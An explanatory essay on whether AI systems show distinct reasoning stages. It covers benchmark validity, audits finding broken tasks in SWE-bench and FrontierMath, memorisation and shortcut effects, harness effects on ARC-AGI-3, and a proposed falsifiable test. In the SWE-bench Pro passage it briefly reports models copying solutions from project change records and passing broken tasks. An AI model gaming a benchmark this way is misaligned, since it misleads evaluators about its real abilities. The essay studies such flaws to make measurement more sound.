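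OpenAI's five levels, which became public in 2024, look more like stages because their names refer to different kinds of work. In order, the levels are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that can take actions, innovators that help with invention, and systems that can do the work of an organisation. It's also plausible that the last level requires the earlier ones, since an organisation needs members who can reason and act.

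The order of the middle levels is less certain. A program can take actions, such as booking a flight, without solving problems at a human level, so a system could be an agent before it is a reasoner. The short descriptions also don't include a score at which a system passes from one level to the next. If OpenAI or others set a test for each level, the boundary would depend on the pass mark. A system might help to invent a drug but do badly at everyday planning, and nobody has shown that abilities at one level arrive together or that few systems fall between levels.

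The OECD published a set of AI capability scales in 2025. According to the ADeLe Team, experts assign systems to levels on these scales instead of calculating the levels from test results. The team considers this approach simpler and useful for policymakers, but less robust than ratings checked against real performance. Experts can take into account qualities that no benchmark measures, such as how a system organises a long task. But experts who know the level definitions may sort systems into distinct groups even when the underlying abilities vary smoothly, much as raters in interview studies give whole numbers to people who fall between levels.

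## What audits of the tests have found

Any scale based on benchmark scores inherits the benchmarks' faults. Auditors of three leading programming and mathematics tests found errors in roughly 30% to 60% of the questions they examined. Such errors may not change how systems rank, but they may still invalidate a claim about stages, which depends on where and why a system fails.

### Four questions to ask of a test

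Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into narrower kinds, such as content validity and predictive validity. For a test of reasoning depth, these reduce to four questions.

| Question | What to look for in a depth test |
|---|---|
| Does it sample the ability? | Its questions cover several kinds of dependent step, not just the kind that was easiest to collect |
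| Do its parts hang together? | Systems that pass some questions at one depth tend to pass the others at that depth |
| Does it predict other performance? | Depth on this test predicts depth on different puzzles, and predicts it better than it predicts an unrelated skill such as following a format |
| Can a system pass it another way? | Systems score no better than guessing when a question lacks information that the reasoning needs |

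Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark designers handle such questions. They started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences had published by 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

Of these benchmarks, 18.5% tested reasoning. About a fifth of all the papers never defined what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the designers used only data already at hand. Such data can skew a test in unintended ways. For example, the AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

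Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers usually can't tell whether one model beat another by more than chance. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

These counts describe what designers reported, so a benchmark whose paper never discusses validity may still be a good test. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so each percentage is approximate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

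Bean and colleagues examined the benchmark GSM8K in detail and judged it generally valid for school mathematics. But its designers also present it as a probe of reasoning, and they attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logic. A model could therefore fail a six-step problem because it misread a sentence, and the failure would look like a limit on how deeply it can reason.

### Faulty questions and false ceilings

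In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of a real open-source program and a report of a fault, and has to write a repair that passes automatic tests it can't see. OpenAI had already had the problems checked once, in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each candidate problem and the company kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

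OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One test required a function called get_annotation, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those the problem described. One problem described a single fault, but the tests covered three because the original programmers had fixed all three at once.

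Those 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was close to that maximum. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that language models were approaching a limit in their reasoning about code.

Faults in a test can also look like a stage limit at one level. For example, a depth test might have 20 questions at each of five levels, with an answer key that is wrong for some of the harder questions.

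| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a wrong answer key | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Score of a system that solves 95% at every level | 95% | 95% | 90% | 76% | 38% |
| Score of a system that solves 80% at every level | 80% | 80% | 76% | 64% | 32% |

Both systems seem to collapse at level 5, although neither reasons any worse there. Every system fails the same 12 questions, so a Rasch analysis would rate them as extremely difficult and show a wide gap between them and the easier questions. Such a gap is one sign researchers look for when they test for stages.

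Wrong answer keys tend to collect among the questions that look hardest, because systems fail faulty questions as well as difficult ones. If 50 of a test's 1,000 questions are faulty, a system that solves 90% of the sound ones fails 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. A "hard" set built from its failures would be 34% faulty. For a system that solves 99% of the sound questions, the faulty share of failures rises to about 84%, so a fault rate that has little effect on weak systems' results can account for most of a strong system's failures.

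Faults are also hard to find. Epoch AI keeps most of the mathematics problems in FrontierMath private. When mathematicians earlier reviewed a random sample a second time, they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the June update, in which Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The hardest tier was no worse than the others, with 19 faulty problems out of 50.

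Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores rose after the correction but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, reached 88% on the hardest tier. If each of the 19 faults had made the right answer impossible to score, no model could have scored more than 62% on the original version. The old scores were therefore still useful for ranking the models, but not for measuring how much of the mathematics was beyond all of them.

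Faulty questions can raise scores too. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It then audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 tasks broken, and that engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

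The best model's pass rate of 80.3% amounts to 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass, but the engineers chose this as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In the others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

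The earlier audit was very unlikely to catch lenient tests, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. An audit meant to support a claim about depth should also include a random sample of the questions systems get right.

### Answers from memory and from surface cues

A model that has seen a problem and its solution in training can answer without reasoning through it. To check for this in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to do this. The extent of the contamination is unknown because OpenAI published striking examples but not the share of problems affected.

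Memory of the problems does seem to have affected scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's chain of thought included the version of the software in which that parameter first appeared. If memory explains all 31, it added about six percentage points to the model's score. Keeping questions private helps, but a developer may still have access to them. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

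A shortcut can work even on new questions. Suppose a puzzle has twenty handovers, in which Ana gives the key to Ben, Ben gives it to Cleo, and so on. The last person named always has the key. A model that has learned this pattern answers correctly at any length, and a tester would credit it with a reasoning depth of 20 when it had taken a single step. Adding handovers at the end that don't involve the key removes the shortcut.

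In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to separate shortcuts from memory. They deleted every noun from tests in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Without nouns, most of these questions should be very hard to answer. On MNLI, a widely used set, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell from 89% to about 73%. On ANLI, whose questions were written to fool strong models, it fell from 62% to about 39%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Every system that answered directly showed the same contrast between the two sets.

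Memory could explain this if the models had seen more of MNLI, but the researchers found no link between signs of exposure and robustness. They then wrote 368 new questions that no model could have seen. All eight language models held up better without nouns when the new questions imitated MNLI's style, in which words such as "not" and "nobody" often signal a contradiction. Removing small function words, which carry these cues, reversed the advantage. The cues therefore seem to matter more than memory in this case. The one reasoning model, Grok 4.7, lost about as much on both sets, but it answered only 400 questions from each.

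Changing a question's meaning, as the extra coin does in Piaget's problem, can expose a memorised answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also uses paraphrases, which keep the meaning. A model that reasons should still answer a paraphrased question correctly, while one that relies on memory may fail.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea on a larger scale in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the logic the same: dates stayed in order, and the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. Each question still required the same reasoning, but the model could no longer know the facts beforehand.

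All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when the replacements changed the correct answer. On questions that needed reasoning, their accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions, so it made about 1.8 times as many errors. Training a model to write a chain of thought raised its accuracy on both versions but didn't close the gap.

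The models were not simply reciting facts, since only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to the fictitious reasoning questions matched the answer for the real article. Where the correct answer was the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious one. One possible explanation is that memory supplies some correct answers about real articles when the reasoning goes wrong. Unfamiliar names may also be harder to keep track of.

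A loss of seven points is too small to suggest that the models can't reason, but it can change their measured depth. *SanSi* uses a 75% cut-off, so a model that correctly answers 79% of familiar four-step questions and 72% of unfamiliar ones would have a depth of four on the familiar test and three on the unfamiliar one.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised AIME problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the letters of every word, and told the models how to undo each change. Leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy, but the accuracy of openly available ones fell by up to 54% on average. However, undoing a change takes many extra steps, so a model may fail before it reaches the mathematics.

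To avoid this issue, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unaltered, unrelated problems in one request and scored only the last. The open models did worse on that problem when others came before it. If a test puts all its levels into one conversation, from easy to hard, scores could therefore fall at the highest levels only because those questions come last.

### What system does a score measure?

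ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize, the organisation that created it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, not only on the share of games it solves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published two main scores for that model on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The two scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, as the table shows.

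| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrected a widely repeated comparison, which it had made itself, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, and ARC Prize calls it a "step-function change". But the two models are successive commercial products, and they differ in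 too many ways for the gain to show a change of stage.

Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 had already misled people about what models could do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 recordings of play and reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's engineers then looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out each game again at every move.

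OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra showed a larger effect. Neither result shows how GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 would have done with a better memory.

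Both harnesses measure a model combined with software. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness puts every developer's model under the same minimal conditions, which a future general intelligence should be able to handle. But these conditions don't suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it puts them at a disadvantage, and a low score is then poor evidence of how well they can reason.

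The Provider Adapter's score is better evidence of what Astra can do, because the harness only preserves the model's own work. Other software can contribute to the solution itself. In a further test, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The voting system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi also combined the model's work with outside help, since researchers had supplied the strategy.

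A system that succeeds without luck, memory or a shortcut can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task under those conditions. Claude refused many of Golikov and colleagues' disguised problems, and those refusals earned no marks but gave no information about its mathematical ability. Testing a model only once can also hide an ability. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Bean and colleagues cite researchers who found that models could do tasks they were unlikely to complete on any one try.

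Repeated failures cannot prove that a system lacks an ability, but failures across varied setups make it more likely that the ability is missing. Researchers who claim a limit should therefore report the harnesses, the settings and the number of attempts they used.

### A test that could support a stage claim

A claim that AI systems differ in stage has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose the claim is that AI systems fall into two groups, those that can combine two rules and those that can use only one at a time. To test this, each question could describe a series of firings in a pottery kiln, giving the clay, glaze, fuel, day and resulting colour of each. The system predicts the colour of a new firing from five options, so guessing is right 20% of the time.

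| Level | What decides the colour | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An earlier firing was identical | Find it and read off the colour |
| 2 | One ingredient | Compare firings to find out which one |
| 3 | The fuel determines whether the clay or the glaze decides | Find both rules and the condition that selects between them |
| 4 | Two kilns follow the same pattern with different ingredients | Match the patterns and use one kiln to fill a gap in the other |

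The claim predicts a break in performance between levels 2 and 3. To keep the levels equally long, the tester writes a simple program that solves every question and counts the comparisons it makes, then adjusts the number of firings and ingredients until the counts match. The tester also adds irrelevant remarks to even out the number of words. A system may not work the way the program does, so each level also has a set of questions twice as long. If doubling the length of level 2 questions lowers performance as much as moving up to level 3, the break is due to length rather than organisation.

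A generator invents new names for the clays, glazes and colours shortly before the test, and the questions stay private until the test is over. The generator rejects questions that have more than one defensible answer or that a solver could get right by choosing the most common colour. Above level 1, it also rejects questions that a solver could get right by copying the colour of the most similar firing. People then check a random sample from every level, including questions that the systems answered correctly. A second subject, such as plants in a greenhouse, uses the same four levels.

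Each level has 60 questions of each length, and each system attempts every question ten times, each time in a new conversation. Repeating the questions distinguishes between two systems that both score 60%. One may get every question right about six times in ten, which suggests it has the method but makes mistakes. The other may always solve 30 of the questions and do no better than guessing on the rest, which suggests its method covers only some cases.

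Every system takes the test in three harnesses: a plain one that is the same for all, the one its developer recommends, and one that also lets it run code. The tester reports the results with code separately, because a program could do the combining. With two subjects, this comes to 28,800 attempts per system. The test needs about 40 systems of widely varying ability, as unrelated to one another as possible.

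Before running any of them, the tester publishes a rule for rejecting the claim. The claim fails if any of these things happens in the plain or the recommended harness:

1. More than 10 of the 40 systems score between 40% and 80% at level 3. If scores were spread evenly from 20% to 100%, about 20 would fall in that range, and 10 or fewer would do so only about once in 900 tests.
2. Level 2 questions of double length split the systems into the same two groups.
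3. More than four systems change groups between the two subjects, or between the two harnesses.
4. A statistical model with a continuous scale of ability predicts held-back answers at least as well as a model with two groups.

The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but the tester has to fix them before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester could narrow the range in the first condition to between 50% and 70%, find it nearly empty, and report a gap between two stages.
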